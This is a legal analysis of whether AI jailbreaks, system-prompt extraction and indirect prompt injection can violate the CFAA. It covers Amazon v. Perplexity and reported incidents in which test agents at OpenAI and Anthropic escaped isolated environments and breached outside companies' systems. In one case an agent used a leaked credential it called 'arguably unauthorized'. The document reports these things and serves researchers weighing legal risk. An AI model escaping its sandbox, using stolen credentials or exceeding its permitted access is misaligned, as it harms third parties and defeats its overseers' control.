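1. Can anyone reach this part of the system without a login or other permission? If so, the ban on unauthorized access probably does not apply to it.
2. If there is a gate, did the owner let this tester through? A genuine account of the tester's own normally suffices. A stolen password does not.
3. Once inside, did the tester obtain or alter information in an area that the account does not cover? If so, the tester exceeded authorized access, whatever the motive.
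4. Has the owner told this tester to stay out? If so, any further access behind a login is probably unauthorized.
5. Did the tester mean to cause damage? If so, a valid account is no protection under (a)(5)(A).

The researcher in the jailbreak loop has a genuine paid account, so breaking the developer's terms probably does not violate the CFAA, as long as the prompts do not reach a closed area and the researcher does not mean to disrupt the service. Prompts are much riskier if the researcher sends them after the developer has written to say that the researcher may no longer use the service. None of these questions arises for someone attacking downloaded weights on their own computer.

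### Bans, fake accounts and differences between courts

For AI researchers, the least settled part of the test is whether an account ban revokes authorization. A personal letter like Facebook's clearly does in the Ninth Circuit. An automated notice that closes an account for breaking the rules is closer to the automatic cancellation that the court declined to consider. However, the user learns from such a notice that access has ended, and may not learn this from an IP address block.

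In 2022 a California federal judge ruled on BrandTotal's use of software that collected data from Facebook and Instagram while participants were logged in. According to Courthouse News, he found that BrandTotal violated the CFAA by continuing this collection after Meta, which owns both networks, had disabled BrandTotal's accounts. He also held that using fake accounts to reach password-protected pages broke the law, but visiting pages that needed no password did not. The amount of Meta's loss remained in dispute until BrandTotal conceded in a *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Permanent Injunction and Dismissal* (2022) that the loss met the $5,000 threshold.

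The ruling on fake accounts is hard to reconcile with *Sandvig*, where false accounts were acceptable. One possible distinction is that Wilson and Mislove planned to use sites that had never told them to leave, while Meta had already acted against BrandTotal. The number of accounts and their purpose may also influence judges. In May 2024 another California judge allowed Meta's CFAA claim against the surveillance company Voyager Labs to proceed, but did not establish that Voyager had broken the law. *Facebook Makes Some Progress Against a Scraper* reports the main allegation, that Voyager created thousands of fake accounts and sold the data it collected. A researcher who loses an account for jailbreaking and opens another under a false name is using a fake account after being told to leave, and should not count on *Sandvig* for protection.

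The law also depends on where a case is heard. Before *Van Buren*, federal appeals courts in four regional circuits accepted that misusing permitted access could be a crime, while at least three others took a narrower view. *Van Buren* largely ended that split, but courts still differ over what counts as a gate. In 2003 the First Circuit, which covers part of New England, suggested that a website could forbid access to pages without passwords just by saying so clearly. That suggestion may not survive the Supreme Court's footnote.

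The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, has read the CFAA most narrowly. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, an employee logged in to her employer's network as a colleague and emailed the colleague a spreadsheet of passwords, which broke the employer's computer-use rules, according to FBT Gibbons' *Third Circuit Aligns with the Supreme Court's Limit on the Scope*. In August 2025 the court ruled that current employees who break such rules do not violate the CFAA without evidence of "code-based hacking". Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025) describes the question as new for that court. Business Law Today's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* reports that the court regarded the borrowed login as access. But the Ninth Circuit had earlier held that a former employee who used current employees' logins acted without authorization. The results may differ because one case involved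 current staff and the other a former employee, so an outside tester should not assume that a borrowed password is safe even in the Third Circuit.

In October 2025, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, as Proskauer reports. In December, the employer asked the Supreme Court to intervene, arguing in its *Application to Recall and Stay Mandate to Justice Alito* (2025) that nothing in the statute requires code-based hacking.

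### State law

State laws can cover conduct that the CFAA does not. Section 502 of California's penal code applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and, without permission, takes, copies or uses its data. The Ninth Circuit has noted that the statute requires only knowing access, not unauthorized access. As worded, it could therefore apply to a customer who logs in properly but copies data the provider has forbidden customers to copy. But courts have often reached the same result under section 502 and the CFAA, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Power Ventures* and in its 2026 ruling on AI browser agents, *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

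An owner may also sue under state law for trespass to chattels, or interference with someone else's movable property, including a server. The Ninth Circuit left open whether collecting data from a public website can qualify, and listed cases on both sides. In 2000, a federal court in California found that eBay would probably win such a claim against a site that copied its auction listings, even without physical harm to its servers. In 2003, California's Supreme Court required actual or threatened injury to the property. Under that rule, an owner would have a stronger claim over a weekend of automated prompts that slows a chatbot for other customers than over a few dozen prompts typed by hand.

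## Whether a prompt can be a break-in

A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot from a paid account has already logged in. The CFAA can still apply if the prompts obtain information from a part of the system that the account does not cover, but it is unsettled whether jailbreak prompts do this. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo and colleagues found it unclear whether the law covers hypothetical attacks on machine-learning systems. They worried that courts would struggle to separate dangerous tricks, such as making a driverless car misread its surroundings, from legitimate ones. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still calls the law's application to attacks on AI a significant open question.

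### The argument that jailbreaking is hacking

The main argument for liability comes from Kilovaty's law review article *Hacking Generative AI* (2025) and the essay that preceded it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. *Van Buren* asks whether a gate keeps the user out of part of a computer system, and code can be such a gate.
2. An AI system's safety restrictions are code that separates permitted content from forbidden content.
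3. A jailbreak gets past that code, so the user reaches a part of the AI that the developer had closed.
4. The answer is information obtained from a computer, whether the system had stored it or generated it on the spot.
5. The user acts intentionally, and the wording can prove it. Some jailbreaks end in a string of letters and symbols that has no purpose except to defeat the refusal.

The essay calls this access "without authorization", while the article says the user exceeds authorized access. The article's version fits a paying customer better, since the customer has permission to use the model. It is also harder to prove, because someone has to identify the closed area the customer reached.

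Kilovaty relies on a comparison between jailbreaking and SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary input box, such as a search field, to reveal or change restricted data. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), considered SQL injection "unauthorized and illegal". Khanna, a Cornell student, explains in *Ignore Prior Instructions* (2026) that Kerr took this view because SQL injection goes against the intended function of a web browser and breaks the norms for getting information from a server. A jailbreak also uses an ordinary input box in a way the owner did not intend.

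Kilovaty would limit charges to serious cases, such as jailbreaks that produce malicious code or sexual images of children. But a limit based on how dangerous the output is might not protect safety researchers, who often try to elicit the most dangerous output a model will give. To protect them, the law would also need to consider their purpose, and Kilovaty does suggest giving more weight to the user's state of mind. It is also unclear how a court would decide whether a jailbroken answer was worth more than $5,000, which would make the offence a felony.

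### Whether a refusal is a gate

The second premise is the weakest. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) considers it a stretch to call jailbreaking hacking, because the user doesn't bypass an actual code restriction or fake a password. The user asks a question the developer didn't want the model to answer, and the model answers it.

Chatbots refuse requests in different ways, and some look more like gates than others. Many products have filters, which are separate programs that check each incoming message and outgoing answer. A filter is ordinary code. But a model may also refuse because of its training, or because the operator instructed it to in the system prompt, a hidden set of instructions in plain English. Kilovaty describes the restrictions as "hard-coded", which fits a filter much better than trained behavior or an English sentence.

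Even a content filter differs from a password check, because it examines the message, not the sender, and no customer has a credential that bypasses it. It would probably not count as the kind of authentication gate the court looked for in *Sandvig*. Kilovaty also finds it hard to say whether an AI restriction is what Kerr calls a "real barrier" or a "speed bump".

Models are also unpredictable, in that the same prompt may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, which fits poorly with the image of a gate that is either up or down. However, unpredictability alone does not determine whether a prompt can be a break-in, since someone who guesses thousands of passwords still breaks in when one of them works. The better distinction is that a successful jailbreak does not identify the user as someone with a right to enter, the way a correct password does.

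Unpredictability matters more to intent. An ordinary user can get a forbidden answer by accident, so one such answer is weak evidence of intent. A tester who sends ten thousand automated variations on a request leaves no doubt about wanting the answer. Automation makes intent easier to prove, but it doesn't make a refusal a barrier to access.

### Whether the answer comes from a closed area

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, 2024) think liability depends mainly on what counts as a separate "area" of an AI system, a question they say Kilovaty did not explore in depth. *Van Buren* gives files, folders and databases as examples of areas, but these are little help in identifying the areas of a language model.

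Albert and colleagues find two readings in the Court's opinion. Some passages suggest that a user must enter the closed area to be liable. A jailbreaker who types into the permitted box is like a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret, which may be wrong but isn't breaking and entering. Other passages suggest that it is enough for the user to obtain information from an area that was off limits. On that reading, the thief could be liable, and a simple safety filter might be enough to put information off limits. Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

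Even the second reading is hard to satisfy with a jailbroken answer about explosives. Kilovaty is probably right that generated text counts as information, but the information must also come from a part of the system that is closed to the user, and the same model writes both the forbidden and the permitted answers. Albert and colleagues suggest that liability would widen if a language model were just a powerful database with no separate areas. That seems instead to narrow liability, because a customer whom the developer allows to prompt an undivided model has access to all of it.

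### Attacks by route and effect

Albert and colleagues classify prompt injections as direct or indirect, and by whether they only retrieve information or also harm the system. They count jailbreaks as prompt injections. The easiest case to judge is an attacker who has no right to use the system, such as one who has bypassed a login. That attacker violates section 1030(a)(2) by obtaining any information, and good motives are no defence. The table gives their view of an attacker who has a right to use the system.

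| Attack | Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Sending a harmful command, (a)(5)(A) | Damage through unauthorized access, (a)(5)(B) and (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, retrieves information | Possible, depending on what counts as a closed area | Unlikely, because a leak is not damage | Does not fit someone with authorized access |
| Indirect, retrieves information | Less likely, because an unwitting user's AI does the accessing | Unlikely, because a leak is not damage | Much less likely, because access and intent are unclear |
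| Direct, harms the system | Possible, if the attack also obtains information | Likely, if it disrupts the service or degrades it for others | Does not fit someone with authorized access |
| Indirect, harms the system | Uncertain, and dependent on an untested theory | Uncertain, because it is unclear who sent the command | Uncertain, for the same reasons as (a)(2) |

Courts generally do not treat a leak of confidential information as damage, because the data and the system still work, but they have treated disruption as damage even when the attacker used ordinary messages. In *Pulte Homes*, a federal appeals court held that a union's campaign of calls and emails could count as damage because it reduced a company's ability to send and receive its own. By the same reasoning, a prompt that makes a chatbot unavailable to other customers causes damage, and a prompt that leaves it giving them false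 or biased answers may too. A jailbreak that affects only the tester's own conversation probably causes no damage. Models also develop behavior that their developers did not foresee, so an owner may struggle to prove that a particular prompt caused a lasting change.

Albert and colleagues suggest that the cost of responding to a leak could be enough for liability under (a)(5)(C). But the wording of that offence requires both damage and loss, so a leak alone should not be enough there either.

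### Four acts that the debate often merges

People use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" for acts that carry very different legal risks. Getting a model to write forbidden text is the least risky, because it takes nothing from anyone else's account and leaves the system unchanged. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* considers "hacking" a stretch even for a user who retrains a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, since the developer has already handed over the whole model.

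Extracting a hidden system prompt is harder to classify, and a court could reasonably decide either way. Unlike a jailbroken answer, the system prompt existed before the attack, and the operator had decided that customers should not read it, so it could easily count as off limits. But Bush and Gray explain in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm's briefing, that a model receives the operator's instructions and outside text as a single stream, with no enforced boundary between them. That makes it difficult to describe the instructions as a separate area that the user entered.

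Reaching another user's data is much riskier for the tester. If a prompt makes the insurer's chatbot reveal a stranger's claim, the information comes from a record outside the tester's account, much like the closed folder in *Van Buren*. The comparison with SQL injection works well here because both attacks use a permitted input box to pull restricted records out of a database. Few judges are likely to be persuaded that an English instruction to the model was the only protection when the record is another person's medical claim. A safer test is to open two accounts, where the owner allows that, and try to reach one from the other.

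The fourth act is making an agent do something through its tools. When GPT-Red cancelled another customer's order at the vending machine in OpenAI's office, it changed a record that other people relied on. An outsider who did the same on purpose could be charged under (a)(5)(A) for impairing the integrity of data, even if they had a valid customer account. An attacker can also do this without talking to the agent. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an attack on agents that work with GitHub, where the attacker hid instructions in what looked like a public bug report. An agent that investigated the report could leak the contents of a code repository.

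### The jailbreak loop

The researcher running the jailbreak loop wants only forbidden text. That text probably does not come from a closed area, so the loop is probably lawful under the CFAA. Some risk remains because no appeals court has rejected the broader reading of "off limits", and the thousands of attempts would make intent easy to prove.

The answer could change during the weekend if a jailbreak unexpectedly produces part of another customer's conversation. One accidental reply is not an intentional intrusion, but a loop that scores the leak as a success will steer later prompts toward more leaks, and a researcher who lets it run will find it hard to call those accidental. The judge program should therefore halt the test when personal data appears. The loop should also run slowly, because *Pulte Homes* suggests that a large enough volume of ordinary messages can cause damage, although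 (a)(5)(A) still requires the sender to intend that damage.

### The planted page

In an indirect injection, one party has the intent that section 1030(a)(2) requires and another has the access. In the planted-page test, the researcher intends the agents to follow the page's instructions but never enters anyone's system. The agents enter their users' systems with permission, and the users don't know anything is wrong. Khanna concludes that such an attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorized access. He proposes extending the definition to cover a system that someone has compelled to act outside its user's aims.

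A prosecutor could reply that the researcher used the agent as a tool, much as someone might trick a courier into collecting a parcel. Albert and colleagues discuss this theory for attackers who plant text in training data, knowing that a model will learn from it. They call the theory novel and are not certain that a court would accept it. It seems to fit the planted page at least as well, since the researcher writes the page for agents and hopes they will comply.

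Even if a court accepted the theory, the researcher would obtain very little, only the fact that the agent visited a second address and the network address it came from. Courts have held that merely observing data can count as obtaining it, but any browser reveals these details to every site it visits.

The ban on harmful commands in (a)(5)(A) does not require access, so it suits indirect injection better, but it is unclear whether English text on a web page is a "transmission" of a "program, information, code, or command". One court defined the items in that list as something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something, which would cover hidden instructions to an agent. But in *MBTA v. Anderson* (2008), Boston's transit authority invoked the same provision against students who planned a conference talk on riding the subway for free, and the judge doubted that publishing information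 to an audience was a transmission. The case settled without a written opinion, and a conference audience is different from software that acts on what it reads.

Prompts may also be protected as speech. Albert and colleagues think that courts may protect English prompts more readily than programming code, and that a charge based on an English sentence might fail for restricting too much speech. But one federal appeals court has said that the Constitution does not protect instructions that users are meant to follow mechanically. An agent that obeys a hidden sentence is following instructions in nearly that way.

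The planted page is probably lawful under the CFAA however a court resolves these arguments, as long as the instruction stays trivial, because an extra visit to a web page damages nothing. If the page told agents to forward a private document or delete a file, the researcher would intend the harm that the law covers, and a court would be far more likely to accept the theory that the agent was merely a tool.

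Judges have already punished hidden instructions under other rules. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself filed court papers with invisible white text that told AI reviewers to agree with him. According to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026), the Connecticut judge noticed odd white space on the printed pages in August and took away the man's right to file electronically. In May, a Brazilian labor court had fined two lawyers about $16,500 for hidden text in a petition, even though the court's AI tool had blocked it. Both decisions rest on duties of honesty toward a court, and someone who publishes a web page owes no such duties to AI agents that visit it.

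### What companies have asked courts to decide

OpenAI made the best-known accusation of hacking by prompt in February 2024, when it asked a New York federal court to dismiss a copyright suit by The New York Times. Albert and colleagues report that the company told the court the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that violated OpenAI's terms of use. The accusation was part of a defense against a copyright suit, so the court did not need to rule on the CFAA. But the accusation shows that an AI company may describe unwelcome prompts as hacking when its interests are at stake.

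OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot that answers doctors' clinical questions, went further and sued three competitors in 2025. It filed the first suit, against the Canadian company Pathway Medical, in Massachusetts in February. As Bloomberg Law reported in *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had carried out "dozens" of prompt injection attacks and had impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get past restrictions on non-medical use. OpenEvidence brought five claims: theft of trade secrets, violation of the CFAA, breach of its terms of use, bypassing technical protections in violation of copyright law, and unfair competition.

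Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes only one 15-minute chat, conducted by the company's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, in November 2024. According to the memorandum, the chatbot replied only that the questions were outside its scope, so Pathway obtained nothing. Pathway also argued that the CFAA did not apply to a chatbot that anyone could use without logging in, and that the cost of blocking Pathway's accounts was not a loss the statute covers.

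These defences vary in strength. If Mullie got nothing, the claim under (a)(2) lacks one of its elements, although a prosecutor could still charge an attempt. On loss, *Van Buren*'s remark about technological harms favors Pathway, but Facebook successfully counted staff time as loss in *Power Ventures*. The argument about public access is more doubtful, because a check on who the user is looks more like a gate than a chatbot's refusal to answer does. OpenEvidence gave the public limited use and registered health professionals unlimited use, and it normally asked American professionals for an official provider number. Mullie, who as a Canadian doctor had no such number, allegedly entered an invalid one.

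The judge never had to decide, because OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025 after another defendant, the medical networking company Doximity, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). About a week later, OpenEvidence settled its California suit against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

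In the remaining case, in Massachusetts, Doximity argued that the information could not be secret because OpenEvidence had said in its complaint that the public could easily get it by asking. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secret claim and rewrote the case around unauthorized access and unfair business conduct. The two companies have since settled, as Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. None of the three suits produced a ruling on whether a prompt can be a break-in.

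### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law could still apply to a tester whom the CFAA does not cover. Federal trade-secret law forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation, but allows reverse engineering, or figuring out how a lawfully obtained product works. Bush and Gray think that extracting a system prompt by deception is probably improper. They cite a 1970 decision against people who photographed a half-built chemical plant from the air, although the flight was legal, and a 2020 ruling that copying a public database with software could be improper because the software collected far more than a person could by hand. Under the 2020 ruling, the volume of an automated tester's requests may count against the tester even if each request would be acceptable alone.

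A company would still have to identify a real secret and show that the tester acquired it. Pathway Medical pointed out that Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so a court cannot assume that every system prompt is valuable and secret. But the statute covers acquisition as well as use and disclosure, so a researcher who extracts a whole system prompt and shows it only to its owner could still face a claim. Stopping at the first few words that prove the flaw would be safer.

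## When software does the testing: who gained access and who intended it

The CFAA's basic offence requires a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. When a researcher types a prompt by hand, that person is clearly the researcher. With automated testing, one company can write the software and a customer can start it, while the software itself selects the route to the goal and sometimes the target. A court would then have to decide who gained access and whether anyone intended to.

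In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on who gains access through an AI agent, in a case about online shopping. The law on intent is less developed, although OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that summer that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' systems.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon for the user, including in the user's password-protected account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store, and told it again after the Assistant entered. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to label the Assistant. Browsers send each website a line of text that identifies the software,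 and a line naming the Assistant would have let Amazon block it.

Amazon tried technical blocks and, on October 31, 2025, sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter. In it, Amazon (2025) complained that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to stop its undisclosed use of agents. In November, Amazon sued in federal court in California under section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA and section 502 of the state's penal code.

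The facts looked much like those of *Power Ventures*, where a company worked inside Facebook accounts with the users' consent and carried on after Facebook told it to stop. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She did so mainly because Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access and the users' permission did not change that, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The order barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, as eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold until it could hear Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let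 Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Why the court said the user gained access

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The judges concluded that Perplexity had probably never accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not need to decide whether Amazon had validly barred it.

They began by asking which machines communicated with each other. The law firm WSGR sets out the steps as the court described them:

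1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant looks at the displayed page and sends screenshots and the user's instructions to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back directions for the next operation on the page.
4. The Assistant carries out the operation in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contacted Amazon's. The court took this description largely from a brief by EFF and several other groups.

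Amazon argued that Perplexity had still entered by using the Assistant as its instrument. The court disagreed. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user accessed Amazon with the tool's help. *Van Buren* describes access as entering a system or part of one, and the judges did not think Perplexity did that by receiving screenshots and sending back directions.

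If the Assistant is a tool, it cannot be the offender, but this reasoning does not establish who was using it. The user chose what to buy and Perplexity's servers determined how to move through the site, so the user and Perplexity arguably operated it together. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, recounts how each side tried to settle the question by comparison. Perplexity likened the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper, and the court did not choose between the two comparisons.

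The judges relied instead on the rule that courts resolve doubt about a criminal statute against liability, and on the consequences for users. If Perplexity's access were a crime, the people who asked the Assistant to shop for them might be guilty of helping. The judges thought Congress probably did not intend that.

The judges also had to explain why *Power Ventures* did not decide the case. Ropes & Gray note that the earlier court had assumed, without much analysis, that Power accessed Facebook's servers, and had focused on whether Power had permission. The judges also considered the BrandTotal case, in which the trial judge had cleared a browser extension that only collected pages already sent to the user. The Assistant did more than that extension, but it also left all contact with the website to the user's browser.

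Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason. Section 502 defines access more broadly than the CFAA does, but it still applies to a person who gains access or causes it. The court was also unpersuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm, which was mainly that the Assistant might not find shoppers the best product or price.

### The limits of the ruling

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It was judging only whether Amazon was likely to win on the facts then available, and other circuits need not follow its decision. Cooley says the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. The court left open claims for breach of contract and other civil wrongs, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

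The users' legal position is also uncertain. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but observes that it did not overturn *Power Ventures*, as some had hoped it would. In comments on the post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against the users. He also expects costly disputes about the "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which a software provider counts as the one gaining access.

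The ruling helps researchers most when volunteers run a tool on their own computers to study what a platform shows them. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, called the ruling a win for independent journalism and research. The ruling helps less when a researcher runs an agent alone, because the researcher is then the user and the agent's access is the researcher's own.

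### What Amazon did next

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). It argued that the judges should have deferred to the trial court's findings of fact and applied an earlier Ninth Circuit decision (MLex, 2026). On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

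*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court on September 21, accusing Perplexity of making a false statement to the Ninth Circuit about what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers did contact Amazon's, the August ruling loses its main factual support.

Amazon had also begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had agreed to. If the user is the one who gains access, a warning shown to the user may matter more than a letter to the agent's developer. But *Power Ventures* held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, and Amazon objected to the agent without closing the shopper's account.

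### Two ways to run a testing service

Suppose an insurer subscribes to a chatbot that a software company runs on its own servers, and wants to know how easily it leaks data. An installed testing service gives the insurer a program that runs on the insurer's computer and logs in with the insurer's account. The program sends the chatbot's answers to the testing company, whose servers generate the next attack. With a hosted service, the insurer enters the chatbot's address and an access key on a website, and the testing company's servers send the attacks themselves.

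| | Installed service | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that contacts the chatbot | The insurer's | The testing company's |
| Who probably gains access | The insurer | The testing company, and perhaps the insurer as well |
| Closest case | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | *Power Ventures* |
| If the chatbot's owner tells the testing company to stay out | The testing company has a good argument that it never entered | Any further access is probably unauthorized |

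The installed service is still in a weaker position than Perplexity. A Comet user decides what to buy, whereas the insurer may only press a start button, after which the testing company's servers compose every attack. A court could well treat that as enough control to make the access the company's own. The ruling also covers only access. Section 1030(a)(5)(A)'s ban on harmful commands applies whichever machine sends them, and a company that knowingly helps a customer commit an offence can face charges for aiding it.

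Choosing the installed design moves much of the legal risk to the customer, who probably understands it less than the testing company does. The design affects who needs the chatbot owner's permission, but someone needs it under either design. If the owner has agreed to the test, either service can run it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Nobody in the Amazon case suggested that the Assistant had shopped without being told to. But AI agents under test have gone well beyond their instructions, most seriously in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

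OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well models find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI permitted the agents to attack practice software inside an isolated environment, whose only intended link to the outside was an internal service for installing software packages. It had also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking, to measure the most they could do (OpenAI, 2026).

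The agents got around the controls and reached the internet. Many were stuck on very hard tasks and went looking for the answers. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into accounts on four other services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading software would require more.

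Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19. On July 20, it connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company the same day, so Hugging Face learned the source nine days after the compromise began. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and has since restricted access to the research model that caused most of the damage, isolated its tests more strictly and expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning.

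### Anthropic's disclosure

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review the records of its own security evaluations. The review found that several Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the production systems of three outside organizations, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a briefing from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some of the test environments connected. Two of the three had not noticed anything until Anthropic's review.

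OpenAI's agents overcame barriers that OpenAI had built, while Anthropic mistakenly believed that a barrier existed. This difference matters legally, as does the possibility that Anthropic's models had less reason to recognize that the systems they were attacking were real.

### Whether anyone intended the access

OpenAI cannot easily use Perplexity's defence. It built the agents, ran them on its own machines and set their task, so no separate user directed them. If the agents were tools, they were OpenAI's. A prosecutor would find intent harder to prove, since no employee appears to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

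Criminal law sometimes transfers intent, so that someone who shoots at one person and hits another is still guilty. OpenAI had no criminal intent to transfer, because it meant its agents to attack practice targets on its own machines, which is lawful. This answers a prosecutor who argues that OpenAI meant the agents to break into computers and that it hardly matters which ones.

One agent wrote in its reasoning that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. If a human employee had written that, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of guilty knowledge and might be able to attribute that knowledge to the company. The Ninth Circuit, however, views agents as tools, and a tool has no state of mind to attribute to the company. The agent's statement becomes evidence against the company mainly if a person reads it and lets the agent continue.

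The same analysis applies to smaller companies. In the vendor scan, an insurer has hired a company to attack its chatbot. Suppose the agent finds a password for the payment firm and logs in. The payment firm never agreed to the test, so the access is unauthorized. But if the testers told the agent to attack only the chatbot and took sensible steps to keep it there, they did not intend that login. If one of them sees it in the log and lets the run continue, they will struggle to argue that the next login was unintended.

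A tester cannot avoid responsibility by letting the software choose the victim. CodeWall says its agent suggested McKinsey as a target, but CodeWall then had the agent attack McKinsey. Someone who tells an agent to find and break into any weak website intends unauthorized access, even if they don't know which site the agent will choose.

### The Morris precedent

*United States v. Morris* (1991) is the best-known ruling on software that did more than its author intended. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He tried to keep it from disrupting the computers it reached, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities, government agencies and military sites.

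A federal appeals court upheld Morris's conviction even though his aim was to expose security flaws. The CFAA at the time punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused damage. The court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, so the government did not have to prove that Morris meant to cause damage.

Cohen and colleagues treat *Morris* as support for charging a company whose AI agent escapes. They pair it with *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 decision that let a CFAA claim go ahead against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage. Both cases fit an escape from a closed test poorly, because at OpenAI the access itself was accidental. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche sent its update to its customers' cars on purpose, so only the harm was accidental in those cases.

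*Morris* poses a much greater legal risk to testers who aim their software at other people's systems. If a researcher releases an agent on the open internet to probe strangers' chatbots, and it logs in without authorization and deletes records, the researcher could not use a lack of intent to cause damage as a defense. It also would not help that the agent had acted for days without further instructions, because Morris's program ran without any too.

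### Recklessness

Cohen and colleagues think the most promising charge is reckless damage under section 1030(a)(5)(B). They say a prosecutor could argue that a company acts recklessly if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, disables the safeguards and leaves even a restricted internet connection.

OpenAI's own account supports the argument. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the internal package service, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked the service offline. OpenAI investigated, found that the agents had taken control of the service, and resumed its security evaluations on July 7. The agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI also concludes that its product safeguards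 would have identified the activity as unsafe.

OpenAI could defend itself on several grounds. It had repaired the known weakness before restarting, and the agents then exploited one that nobody had known of. It says that the people handling the July outage did not understand what the earlier signs meant, and courts disagree about whether to combine what different employees knew when deciding what a company knew. Finally, testing the limits of a model's abilities requires switching off some of the usual safeguards, which gives OpenAI a reason for doing so, but not for monitoring the agents so poorly.

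The larger obstacle is that the statute requires intentional access, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. However careless OpenAI was, a prosecutor would first have to show that it meant its agents to enter someone else's computer. Section 1030(a)(5)(C) also requires intentional access. This requirement, which Cohen and colleagues do not address, makes their theory weaker than they suggest.

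Damage is also uncertain. Copying private files probably does not count, but running unauthorized code on production servers comes closer to impairing a system's integrity. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The recklessness argument looks even weaker in Anthropic's case, given the known facts. A configuration error that nobody noticed is normally negligence, which the CFAA does not punish. The next developer to make the same mistake will have a weaker excuse, because there have now been two public warnings.

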